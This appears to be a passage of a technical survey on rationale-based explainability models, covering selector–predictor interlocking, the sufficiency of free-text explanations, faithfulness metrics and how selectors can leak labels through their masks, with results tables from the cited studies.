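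1. By chance, the selector begins by keeping mostly the sentences about looks.
2. The predictor trains on these and learns to guess the smell rating from them.
3. When the selector tries a sentence about smell, the predictor does badly, because it has seen few of them.
4. The selector goes back to the sentences about looks, and the predictor gets even less practice with smell.

The paper illustrates the trap with made-up losses, which here apply to the two sentences:

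| | Predictor trained on smell | Predictor trained on looks |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps smell | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps looks | 20 | 2 |

A system with a loss of 2 can reach the best outcome, a loss of 1, only by changing the selector and the predictor together. Changing only the selector raises the loss to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20.

Changing the selector gradually doesn't help either. Let p be the probability that the selector keeps the sentence about smell. If the system uses whichever of these two predictors has the lower loss, that loss is the smaller of 20 − 19p and 2 + 8p. It climbs from 2 at p = 0 to 7.3 at p = ⅔, then falls to 1 at p = 1, so gradient descent that starts near p = 0 goes back to p = 0. The paper proves more generally that the lowest loss available for a given selector is a concave function of the selector's probabilities, so the low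 points tend to be at the extremes, where the selector always makes the same choice.

The researchers then caused interlocking on purpose. They first trained the 2016 model's predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, which is usually about the beer's appearance, and then trained the selector and predictor together to predict the smell rating.

| Epochs on opening sentences | Accuracy | Agreement with human highlights (F1) | Reviews where the selector kept the opening sentence |
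|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 14.5% |
| 15 | 80.4 | 49.3 | 31.2% |
| 20 | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.5% |

The opening sentence was the right choice in only 0.5% of the test reviews. Agreement with the human highlights fell by 50 points while accuracy fell by only 6, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could miss the problem. Milder signs of the problem appeared in ordinary training. With palate as the label, the selector kept remarks about the overall impression in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven epochs.

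Spurious cues can start the process too. In another test, the researchers put a comma or a full stop at the start of each review, chosen to match the label 75% of the time. When the label was palate, the selector kept the opening sentence in every test review, and accuracy was 80.0%. With a mark that matched 70% of the time, it usually found better sentences, and accuracy was 83.9%. This further weakens step 2 of the robustness argument, because a jointly trained selector can settle on a spurious cue even when a genuine feature would predict the label better.

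In *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (2025), Liu, Deng and colleagues tracked the 2016 design as it learned to rate the appearance of beers from reviews. After about 100 epochs, the selections before and after an update differed by only about 4%, or roughly two words in a long review. Agreement with human highlights and accuracy on held-out reviews had both stopped improving, but training accuracy kept rising as the predictor overfitted to a very narrow set of selections.

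Liu and colleagues explain this by splitting the error that guides the selector into two parts:

prediction error = uncertainty left by the rationale + the predictor's failure to use the rationale well

The best rationale leaves the least uncertainty about the label, but a predictor with little training on similar rationales may still predict poorly from it. On some hotel-review tasks, the trained predictor was less accurate with text highlighted by people than with text chosen by the selector.

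### Remedies for interlocking

Liu and colleagues tried to fix this by training the predictor on random selections for 300 epochs, so that it would be trained equally on all parts of the text. They then froze the predictor and trained the selector for another 300 epochs. This failed because about 82% of the words in these reviews have nothing to do with appearance, and the predictor learned too little from random samples.

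VER (vicinal evaluation rationalization) randomises only part of the selection. While the predictor trains, VER swaps about 30% of the selected words for other words from the same review. It makes no swaps at test time, so the exclusion guarantee is unaffected. Agreement with human highlights rose from 51.2 to 59.9 on palate and from 66.5 to 72.0 on appearance, but only from 46.8 to 48.0 on hotel service.

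Other remedies add a *guidance module*, an extra network that reads the whole text during training. The 2021 interlocking paper added a second predictor that uses attention to weight all the words, and penalised disagreement between the two predictors. This raised agreement on palate from 51.0 to 58.0 in ordinary training. But after 20 epochs on opening sentences, the selector still kept the opening sentence in 97% of the palate reviews.

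*Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (Hu and Yu, 2024) presents G-RAT, a method that uses the guidance module to help train both the selector and the predictor. Early in training, the module's word weights, with some random noise added, guide the selector's choice of words. This influence fades as training goes on, and a different penalty pushes the predictor's output toward the module's predictions. The module is used only during training. In the same test on palate, G-RAT reached an agreement of 59.0, compared with 0.6 for the 2016 model.

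Hu and Yu also tested G-RAT on selectors they had deliberately corrupted so that the position of the kept word revealed the label. G-RAT recovered from moderate corruption but not from severe. In one palate test, agreement was only 1.1 while accuracy was 82.6%.

If the module relies on a spurious cue, its weights will lead the selector to that cue, so guidance has the same drawback for robustness as FRESH's importance scores.

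Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, avoid the problem by passing no gradients between the two parts. Their method, GenSPP, works on a population of selectors:

1. Train a new predictor from scratch for each selector, with the selector frozen.
2. Score each pair on its predictions and on how short and unbroken its rationales are.
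3. Combine the parameters of high-scoring selectors and add small random changes.
4. Train new predictors for the resulting selectors, keep half of the population for their high scores and draw the rest at random with a preference for high scores, then repeat.

With this method, an old predictor that has adapted to a bad selector can't put a good selector at a disadvantage. On HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech, its selections scored 42.6 for agreement with human highlights, compared with 36.2 for G-RAT, the best of four rivals. Its classification score was slightly lower than any rival's, at 69.7 against 73.9 for G-RAT.

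GenSPP kept an average of only 0.75 words per post because it learned to keep nothing from posts without hate speech. An empty rationale can therefore reveal the label, yet the method's length penalty rewards it. The search is also slow. One run took about 78 minutes, compared with about 4 for the competing methods, even though the networks were small and no post was longer than 30 tokens. Ruggeri and Signorelli expect parallel computing to speed up the search, but they did not test the method on transformers or long documents.

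### Choosing between joint and separate training

Joint training has no clear advantage in accuracy. With 20% of the text kept, SPECTRA scored .80 on SST and .92 on AG News, each within .01 of the original FRESH results. The comparison is rough because these figures come from separate experiments. FRESH later did much better on SST with improved importance scores.

For a classifier built on a pretrained transformer, separate training is the safer choice. When Liu and colleagues used small recurrent networks, the 2016 design scored 66.5 for agreement with human highlights on beer appearance, but they cite a score of only 25.2 with BERT. The BERT version kept less of the text (10% instead of about 15%), but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Ruggeri and Signorelli also say the value of transformers in jointly trained systems is debated because of interlocking.

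Joint training makes more sense when a full-text model's scores lead to poor selections, or when people have highlighted some of the training texts. Paranjape and colleagues gave their joint model highlights for a quarter of the training examples and compared it with a selector and predictor trained one after the other on highlights and labels. The joint model did better on MultiRC (66.4 against 63.3) and on FEVER, where the task is to check claims against a document (88.8 against 85.0). It did far worse on Evidence Inference (46.7 against 70.8), where the passages it was given often lacked the evidence and the other system used a version of BERT trained on scientific text.

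Developers who train jointly should use several seeds and track the share of text kept in each run. They also need to read some of the rationales, because a run whose rationales are empty or misplaced can be nearly as accurate as a good one.

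## Judging whether the explanation contains enough to answer

A select-then-predict model can be accurate only if its rationales are sufficient, because the predictor receives nothing else. This design suits tasks where the answer lies somewhere in a passage. Most film reviews contain text that reveals the verdict, so people could usually label a review from FRESH's selection alone.

Other questions require knowledge that the text does not contain. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives an example from a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life: "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The right answer depends on knowing that people usually enjoy eating with friends, which no selection of words from the question states. A predictor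 with that knowledge might still choose "have fun" after seeing only "with friends", but the reader would not see the fact that connects the two.

A *free-text rationale*, an explanation written in new sentences, can supply the step. The human explanation for this question is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." It makes sense beside the question, but a predictor that sees only the explanation and the options has to find the option that fits the explanation. That is easy here because "a good time" is close in meaning to the option "have fun". It is harder with the explanation "A woman is not a person", which could support either "contradiction" or "entailment" depending on the sentences it refers to.

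### Explaining first, then answering

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether free-text explanations contain enough to answer from. They used T5-Base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters, and trained separate copies for different jobs:

- The *explanation writer* turns the input into an explanation. It learns from human explanations and never receives the answers.
- The *predictor* chooses an answer from an explanation. For multiple-choice questions it also gets the options, but not the question.
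- The *joint model* reads the input and writes an answer followed by an explanation.
- Two more copies answer from the input alone, and from the input and an explanation together.

The explanation writer and the predictor form a *pipeline*, the free-text counterpart of a select-then-predict model. The joint model has no exclusion guarantee, because it reads the whole input before it answers. (It is also different from a jointly trained selector and predictor, where the predictor still sees only the selected words.)

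The experiments used the sentence pairs of e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, which adds human explanations to the everyday questions. Version 1.0 has three answer options per question and version 1.11 has five. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained the predictor on human explanations, then tested it on explanations from three sources. The table shows the predictor's accuracy in percent.

| Source of the explanations | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
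|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation writer | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Joint model | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| People | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |

Guessing would be right about 33% of the time on e-SNLI and CoS-E v1.0, and 20% of the time on v1.11. The pipeline did much better than that, but it got almost half of the questions in CoS-E v1.0 wrong.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the pipeline, because its predictor had trained only on human explanations and was then given machine-written ones. FRESH trains its predictor on the selector's own output, and a pipeline trained the same way might have done better.

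### Why the explanation writer has to guess the answer

The model that writes explanations must already favour "have fun" to write that a hamburger with friends indicates a good time. If it favoured "indigestion", it would need to write about greasy food instead. So it has to choose an answer first, but it isn't given the correct answers during training and can only learn them indirectly, from the human explanations.

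This is easier on e-SNLI, which has about 549,000 training examples and only three labels, than on CoS-E v1.0, which has 7,610 training examples and 6,387 different answer options across the dataset. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why the joint model, which does train on the answers, wrote only slightly more useful explanations on e-SNLI but clearly better ones on CoS-E.

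Much of the decision therefore happens before the predictor runs, as in the "Iran" example. A reader can see what the predictor received, but not why the explanation writer selected "have fun".

### What it costs to hide the question

Poor explanations are only part of the problem. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether even good explanations contain enough to answer by giving the predictor only human explanations and comparing it with a model that received the same explanations and the input.

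| What the model received | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input alone | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
| Human explanation alone | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Human explanation and input | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |
| Gain from restoring the input | +1.05 | +5.58 | +12.21 |

Human explanations were clearly not sufficient on CoS-E. Restoring the input produced only a small gain on e-SNLI, probably because its creators asked people to make each explanation self-contained. There were also few errors left to remove on e-SNLI. Restoring the input removed about 45% of them, compared with 37% and 39% on the two versions of CoS-E.

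The large gain on v1.11 may reflect the dataset as much as reasoning. The human explanations in v1.11 contain some noise and average 7 tokens, compared with 13 in v1.0.

On all three datasets, a human explanation alone gave better results than the input alone. People wrote these explanations to justify the correct answer, so this doesn't mean that a pipeline could beat an ordinary model. Machine-written explanations lowered accuracy even when the model also had the question. On CoS-E v1.0, accuracy fell from 69.16% with the question alone to 57.05% with both. The model was trained on human explanations, which nearly always support the right answer, so it had probably learned to rely on whatever explanation it got.

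The joint model had half as many parameters as the pipeline but was more accurate. It answered 64.84% of the CoS-E v1.0 questions correctly, compared with 53.47% for the pipeline and 69.16% for the model that produced only answers. On e-SNLI, the three models' accuracies were within two percentage points of each other.

More recent results suggest the opposite, but for a different kind of pipeline. In their work on overdose deaths, Gupta and colleagues also tried explanations made of fixed sentences, such as one stating that injection equipment was at the scene. With these explanations, the two-stage system did better than the joint one, with a macro F1 of .812 against .779 for Llama-3.1 and .776 against .768 for Qwen3. Its second stage read the full report as well as the explanation, so the explanation did not have to contain enough to answer on its own.

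### Testing whether answer and explanation belong together

A joint model avoids the sufficiency problem, but its design does not ensure that the explanation and the answer are linked. T5 writes the answer first, so the explanation cannot have influenced it. The model could learn to answer questions and to imitate human explanations as two separate skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed two tests for a link between a model's answers and its explanations.

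They call the first *robustness equivalence*. "Robustness" here means only that the answer and the explanation withstand noise to a similar degree. It has nothing to do with resisting spurious cues, and a joint model that bases both outputs on the same spurious cue could pass. The test has four steps:

1. Add random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens, a little at first and then more.
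2. At each noise level, record how many answers change and how many are still correct.
3. Measure the quality of the explanations written at that level, as the accuracy of a model given the input and the explanation minus the accuracy of a model given the input alone.
4. Check whether answers and explanations get worse at about the same noise level.

If noise made the answers worse but not the explanations, or the other way round, the two could not be closely linked. On CoS-E v1.0, accuracy dropped most between noise variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. On the hamburger question, for example, the model answered "have fun" and gave a fitting explanation up to 15, but at 20 it gave no valid answer and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Wiegreffe and colleagues reached similar conclusions for the other two datasets.

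This is fairly weak evidence of a link, because the model writes the answer and the explanation as one string from the same noisy input. With enough noise, T5 stops writing sentences and even omits the marker that separates the answer from the explanation, in which case the test counts the answer as wrong. Answering and explaining could therefore fail together even if the two skills were unrelated.

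An answer and its explanation can also both stay stable under noise even when the explanation doesn't support the answer. For one question, the joint model answered "stress" and explained that "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter", which gives no reason for the answer. Yet the answer stayed the same up to a noise level of 15 and the explanation changed only slightly, which is the pattern the test looks for.

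The second test, *feature importance agreement*, asks whether the same input tokens matter for both outputs:

1. Use gradients to score how much each input token matters to the answer, and separately how much it matters to the explanation.
2. Mask the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens that matter most to the answer, in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a new joint model on the masked data, and check whether its explanations are worse than those of a model trained with random tokens masked.
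4. Do the same in the other direction, masking the tokens that matter most to the explanation and measuring the accuracy of the answers.

The T5 models passed on all three datasets. On CoS-E v1.0, masking the tokens that mattered to the explanation lowered answer accuracy more than random masking, but less than masking the tokens that mattered to the answer.

Wiegreffe and colleagues set a low bar for passing, requiring only a notable difference from random masking in at least one direction. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, criticise both tests for loose thresholds and for design choices that nobody had justified or varied. Retraining raises a further doubt, because two completely separate networks, one answering the question and the other explaining the answer, might well pass. The word "friends" helps with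 both tasks in the hamburger example, so masking it would hurt both networks even though neither's output depends on the other's.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the two properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Failing either test would be a good reason to distrust the explanations, but explanations that pass both may still not reflect what the model used.

### Later tests of joint explanations

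Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this kind measure *self-consistency*, the agreement between a model's outputs, rather than faithfulness to what happens inside it. They do not claim that their own measure, CC-SHAP, captures faithfulness either. CC-SHAP develops the idea behind feature importance agreement but does not require masking the training data or retraining the model. It uses SHAP to score how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then measures how similar the two sets of scores are.

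Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, ran a similar comparison on more than 85,000 answers from two Llama 3 models, with five explanations for each answer. They used two scoring methods that need less computation: LIME, which hides random parts of the input and records how the output changes, and Layer Integrated Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients. For the 8-billion-parameter model on one set of everyday questions, the average rank correlation between the scores for the answer and for the explanation was .18 with LIME and .42 with Layer Integrated Gradients, where 1 would mean the same order of importance.

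The two methods also disagreed about which explanations were most consistent. They chose the same best explanation out of five only about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as often, although Admoni and colleagues call this level of agreement moderate. A verdict on a single explanation may therefore depend entirely on the scoring method.

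Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked whether such measures can recognise an unfaithful explanation. They put altered facts in a model's prompt to create two versions of the model that give the same answer for different reasons. In one version's prompt Rihanna is a researcher, and in the other's she is a lawyer, so both versions answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. For the first version, a good measure should score the "researcher" explanation higher than the "lawyer" one. CC-SHAP did this on about 55% of the fact-checking questions (chance is 50%). On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, none of the seven measures was significantly better than chance.

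A more direct approach is to change the input and see whether the explanation mentions a change that mattered. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) did this with 75 language models by inserting single words. In one e-SNLI example, "greyish" was added before "building" in a description of a man sweeping the ground. Qwen2.5-72B had been 99.8% confident that the description left open whether the man was outdoors. After the change, it was 93.8% confident that he was outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping. Larger and more capable models did better on every measure in the study, but a model can still leave out the word that changed its answer.

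### A practical check

Before hiding the input from a predictor, a developer can measure what this would cost. The check needs three models of the same type, trained on the same examples:

1. One receives only the rationale.
2. One receives the rationale and the full input.
3. One receives only the full input.

The main comparison is between the first two models. If the second is clearly more accurate, the rationales leave out something useful. The third model shows whether the task itself is hard. If all three do badly, a small gap between the first two means little. The rationales should come from the system that will produce them in practice, because human explanations can make a pipeline look far better than it is.

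Comparing the rationale with the full input isn't enough, as the overdose results of Gupta and colleagues show. Qwen3 did as well with the extracted sentences as with the full report, but clearly better with both together, so the rest of the report contained useful information.

A cheaper check, which needs no new training, is the drop in a full-text model's confidence that Chrysostomou and Aletras tried as a shortcut for FRESH. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write this score as

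sufficiency = s(full text) − s(rationale)

where s is the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted from the full text. A lower score is better. A companion score, *comprehensiveness*, measures how far the probability falls when the rationale is deleted from the text, and here a higher score is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model is 95% confident that the review "Lovely amber colour, gorgeous head" is positive, and gives these invented probabilities:

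| Rationale | Rationale only | Rationale deleted | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely amber colour" | .93 | .90 | .02 | .05 |
| "Lovely", "gorgeous" | .85 | .50 | .10 | .45 |

The first rationale scores better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. Sufficiency matters more if the goal is to hide the rest of the text, but the score is still hard to interpret because the model learned from whole texts and may react oddly to fragments. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, BERT was generally less confident when it received only the words people had highlighted, while the newer ModernBERT was generally more confident on the same datasets. The score seems to depend more on how a particular model reacts to the missing context than on how informative the rationale is.

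The version with three trained models still has a flaw, because a rationale that simply states the answer counts as the most sufficient. *REV* (2022) points out that accuracy shows whether an explanation predicts the label, not how much new information it adds. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on true-or-false questions that require several facts. It used the quality measure from Wiegreffe and colleagues, which is the gain in accuracy from adding an explanation to the input. Explanations that listed the relevant facts scored .138, while those that only restated the answer, such as "The answer is True", scored .406.

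Jiang and colleagues' own measure is designed to discount words that give the answer away. A small model finds the words that reveal the label. A second model then rewrites them to suit each possible answer, and the final evaluation model trains on all the versions so that these words no longer help it. On this measure, the lists of facts scored .115 and the restated answers scored .038. For a quick check, a developer can read a sample of the rationales that led the rationale-only model to the correct answer and count how many merely state that answer.

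## Checking whether the selection carries a hidden signal

A selector can encode the answer in its choice of which words to keep. This is harder to notice than a rationale that states the answer outright, because the words themselves may have nothing to do with the label.

Suppose a selector reads a full beer review and classifies the reviewer's opinion of the beer's appearance as positive or negative, with 95% accuracy. It then keeps only the first word of the review if the classification is positive, and only the last word if it is negative. The predictor learns to infer the label from the word's position. For "Pours a lovely amber, smells stale.", it receives "Pours" followed by blanks and predicts "positive".

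This system is right 95% of the time, and the exclusion guarantee holds because the predictor never received "lovely", "amber" or "stale". But the highlighted word doesn't explain the prediction, because any other word in first position would have led to the same answer. The selector made the decision after reading the whole review and used the mask only to pass that decision to the predictor.

Training can even favour such a code. Under the usual length penalty, the penalty for keeping "lovely amber" is twice that for keeping "Pours". *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies jointly trained models with a penalty of this kind. It proves that the best-scoring model keeps at most one feature per input if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels. In a 145-word review, the position of a single kept word is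 enough to tell 145 labels apart. Real training often stops short of this optimum, probably because a predictor can learn from "lovely" long before any code exists.

Removing the blanks, so that the predictor receives only a list of words, would hide the words' original positions. But the selector could still signal the label by keeping a comma for one label and a full stop for the other.

### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

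Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a *Trojan explanation* if it carries information in a form its readers would not expect. The position code and the choice between commas and full stops are both examples. A selector can also signal a label by keeping nothing that points to any other label, as GenSPP does when it gives empty rationales for posts without hate speech.

The "Iran" review shows a different failure, the *dominant selector*, which makes the decision itself and then keeps words that fit it. In Jacovi and Goldberg's scenario, the selector learned from human highlights, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason to dislike a film, so it learned to leave out "Iran". "Disappointed" is a weaker sign of a negative review than "Iran", since people also write "not disappointed". But if the selector keeps "disappointed" only when it has already decided from "Iran" that the review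 is negative, the predictor can rely on "disappointed" completely. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would turn the answer positive, although the predictor never receives either word.

"Disappointed" has its ordinary meaning here, so the selector doesn't need a private code. A model never trained with this selector would probably interpret the word the same way, so a test for private codes can miss a dominant selector.

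Very short rationales make this failure hard to rule out. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two models that both give a positive label to a mixed review of a book holder. One keeps only the word "nice", and the other keeps a summary of the good and bad points. If the predictor sees only "nice", any weighing of price against sturdiness must have happened in the selector. A customer disputing the decision could not tell whether sturdiness had counted.

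### Predicting the decision from the mask alone

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether masks contain usable signals in practice by training a small recurrent network to predict a select-then-predict model's decisions from its masks. The network received only the ones and zeros, not the words. The table shows the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly.

| | SST | AG News | Evidence Inference | IMDB |
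|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 25.0 | 33.33 | 50.0 |
| 2016 model (joint) | 59.7 | 41.4 | 33.45 | 69.11 |
| HardKuma (joint) | 62.8 | 42.4 | – | – |
| FRESH (separate) | 52.22 | 35.35 | 38.88 | 54.23 |

On IMDB, the masks of the 2016 model revealed its decision 69% of the time. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, this does not prove that the predictor used the signal. The mask and the label can also be correlated without any hidden code. If unhappy reviewers tend to leave their verdict to the end, a selector that picks out the verdict will keep words near the end of negative reviews, and a predictor that reads those words doesn't need their position. FRESH's masks also beat chance on all four datasets, though its selector gets no feedback from the predictor and so could not have developed a code with it. The chance figures are also calculated as if a model uses each label equally often.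 If it doesn't, always guessing its most common decision would beat them.

A score near chance would not rule out a hidden signal either, because the small network might fail to find the code, and a code based on particular tokens might leave no trace in the mask. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ran a second test, in which a classifier received only the rationale's length and its counts of capital letters and different punctuation marks. On IMDB, the classifier predicted 57.8% of the 2016 model's decisions from these features, compared with 51.2% when they were taken from the full text. For FRESH the figure was 52.5%. Selection had made these features more informative than they were in the original reviews, though only slightly for FRESH.

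A more direct test of the predictor is to keep the mask and replace the selected words. If "Pours" becomes "Murky" and the prediction is still "positive", the predictor may be using the word's position instead of the word itself.

### Checking facts without the claim

Stronger evidence comes from a task that is impossible without one part of the text. Holvoet's master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (2025), used the claim-checking task FEVER because nobody can tell whether a passage supports a claim without knowing the claim. Holvoet trained a BERT version of VIB with an extra penalty for keeping any word of the claim, and the selector learned to keep none of those words.

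| What the predictor received | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claim and passage | .92 |
| Passage only | .56 |
| Selected words, none from the claim (10% of the text) | .80 |
| Selected words, none from the claim (20% of the text) | .78 |

The predictor received less text than the passage-only model but was at least 22 points more accurate. The selector had read the claim, so its choice of words must have carried the extra information. One rationale was little more than "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia" repeated several times, and the predictor used it to correctly answer that the passage supported the claim.

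Holvoet then gave the rationales to a separate BERT model that had been trained only on full texts. Its accuracy was .49, no better than guessing. The same model scored .84 on rationales from the best ordinary run, which kept 10% of the text, so unfamiliarity with fragments can't explain the low score. The selector and predictor had apparently developed a code that only they could use. Holvoet searched for the code but could not identify it.

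The penalty encouraged this behaviour, but the behaviour also appeared without the penalty. Some ordinary runs kept only 2% to 4% of the claim and still reached a test accuracy of .75 to .77, while others kept up to 94%. The runs differed only in their random seed, so finding no hidden signal in one run is weak evidence that another run has none.

Holvoet reduced the problem by penalising differences between the outputs of the predictor and the separate model on the same rationale. The average accuracy gap between the two models fell from 21 points to 8 when the selector kept 10% of the text, and from 11 points to 3 when it kept 20%.

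### How selection creates a correlation in clean data

A selector can create a misleading pattern even when the data contain no spurious cues. Liu and colleagues explain how in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, the source of the full-stop example. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and every one contains both commas and full stops. Punctuation then reveals nothing about the label. But an untrained selector might happen to keep a full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, and a comma in the rest:

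P(positive | the review contains a full stop) = .5

P(positive | the selector kept a full stop) = .6

The predictor only receives what the selector kept, so it learns to predict "positive" more often when it receives a full stop. The selector can then lower the error by keeping full stops in more positive reviews and commas in more negative ones. As it does so, the correlation between the punctuation mark and the label grows from 60% towards 100%.

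Liu and colleagues also tested how easily a predictor learns from irrelevant snippets. They trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review but gave it no reward for accuracy, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A model trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same snippets, which suggests few of them contained much relevant sentiment.

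The 95% did not carry over to held-out reviews, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A selector without any information about the labels can't encode them in its selections, so the predictor must have memorised which snippets went with which label. The experiment therefore does not demonstrate a hidden signal, but it does show how one could start. If a predictor can achieve a low training error on almost any selection, training does little to push the selector towards a better one.

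Their remedy adds a third network, the *attacker*, which tries to expose such patterns during training:

1. The attacker selects words from a review that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker only has to pick a full stop from a negative review.
2. The predictor trains to give each label equal probability when it receives the attacker's selection.
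3. The selector and predictor also continue their normal training, and the attacker looks for new patterns.

A genuine reason should be harder to attack, since a reviewer who dislikes a beer's looks will seldom call them lovely. Some reviews contain both praise and criticism, so the attacker will sometimes pick a genuine reason too. Liu and colleagues calculate that the predictor should still give positive phrases at least a .75 probability of being positive, as long as these phrases are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

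Agreement with human highlights improved in all twelve comparisons with the 2016 model, by between 0.9 points (beer palate) and 13.6 points (hotel service). All twelve used the same seed. The attacker often succeeded against the ordinary model, but its success rate against the new one was around 50%, about the same as random guessing. This is encouraging, but the predictor had trained against that same attacker. A different attacker might still find patterns that the first one missed.

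### Evaluating with random masks

Jethani and colleagues avoid searching for the code. Their method, EVAL-X, judges rationales with an evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs, never on the selector's choices. Each feature has a 50% chance of staying. A random mask contains no information about the label, so the evaluator can only learn from the content of the kept features.

One study tested several methods on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. L2X, a jointly trained model, was allowed to keep only one pixel per image. Its predictor still identified the digit 96% of the time, because the pixel's location revealed the answer.

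| | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to chance. INVASE and BASE-X, which also train the selector and predictor jointly, lost more than 35 points each.

Training a new model on the selected pixels would not have exposed the problem, because the new model could learn the same code. The same limitation applies to FRESH, whose predictor trains on the selector's output, and to the comparison of three trained models for testing sufficiency. High accuracy in either case shows that the selections reveal the label, but it doesn't show that the meaning of the kept words reveals it.

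EVAL-X is less reliable for very short rationales because it is trained on random masks that keep about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 350. A low score for a single pixel could partly reflect this lack of training. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained on each subset of features and got similar results, but this comparison is only possible with few features. For short text rationales, it would make sense to train the evaluator on random masks that keep about as much text as the rationales do.

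REAL-X uses the same idea to train the predictor. The predictor learns only from random masks, and the selector learns to choose features that help the predictor. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

### Selection without leakage

REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a private code, but its selector still reads the whole input. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, give a condition that rules out hidden signals completely. They say a selector *leaks* if its choice adds information about the label or the hidden features beyond what the kept features reveal. They prove that a selector does not leak if and only if the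 probability of each mask depends only on the features that mask keeps. In the beer review, changing "stale" to "wonderful" must therefore not change the probability of keeping only "lovely amber".

They illustrate leakage with two features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is their sum.

| First feature | Second feature | Label | What the selector keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | First = 1 |
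| 0 | 1 | 1 | Second = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Second = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Neither feature alone determines the sum, but a predictor that uses this selector's rule can always get it right. If the second feature is 1, the sum could be 1 or 2. But the selector keeps that feature only when the first one is 0, so the sum must be 1.

The example also helps explain a disagreement about REAL-X. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) lists it as free of leakage, while Oosterhuis and colleagues find that it leaks. A predictor trained on random masks would not have learned the code in the table. Given no features, it would predict the average label, which is 1. But a selector that reads both features could keep nothing when the sum is 1 and both features otherwise. Every prediction would then be right with half of the features hidden on average, whereas a leak-free selector would have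 to reveal both features every time to be as accurate. REAL-X can therefore block private codes and still allow a dominant selector.

Oosterhuis and colleagues confirmed the leakage on a problem with ten yes-or-no features. The problem was small enough that they could calculate approximately the best accuracy possible without leakage for any number of kept features. REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and a fourth method, TabNet, all exceeded that limit.

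Their own method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), stayed within it. SUWR selects features like this:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Decide whether to stop, using only the features revealed so far.
3. If the decision is to continue, use the same information to choose what to reveal next.
4. Repeat, without hiding anything again, then predict from the revealed features.

SUWR's selector never reads the hidden features, so they can't affect the mask. The exclusion guarantee, which otherwise applies only once the mask is fixed, therefore covers the selection as well. The last step of the robustness argument also holds, because a spurious cue can influence the answer only if it appears in the rationale. SUWR may still include the cue in the rationale.

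The drawback is that SUWR makes its first choice before seeing any of the input, so it follows the same rule every time. This is reasonable for a table of medical results, where each column always has the same meaning. But the third word of a review could be about anything. SUWR might have to reveal many irrelevant words before it found the ones about appearance, and they would all count as part of the rationale. It also has to run the selector again at every step. Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it predicted better than REAL-X on artificial data and small images, but they did not test it on text.

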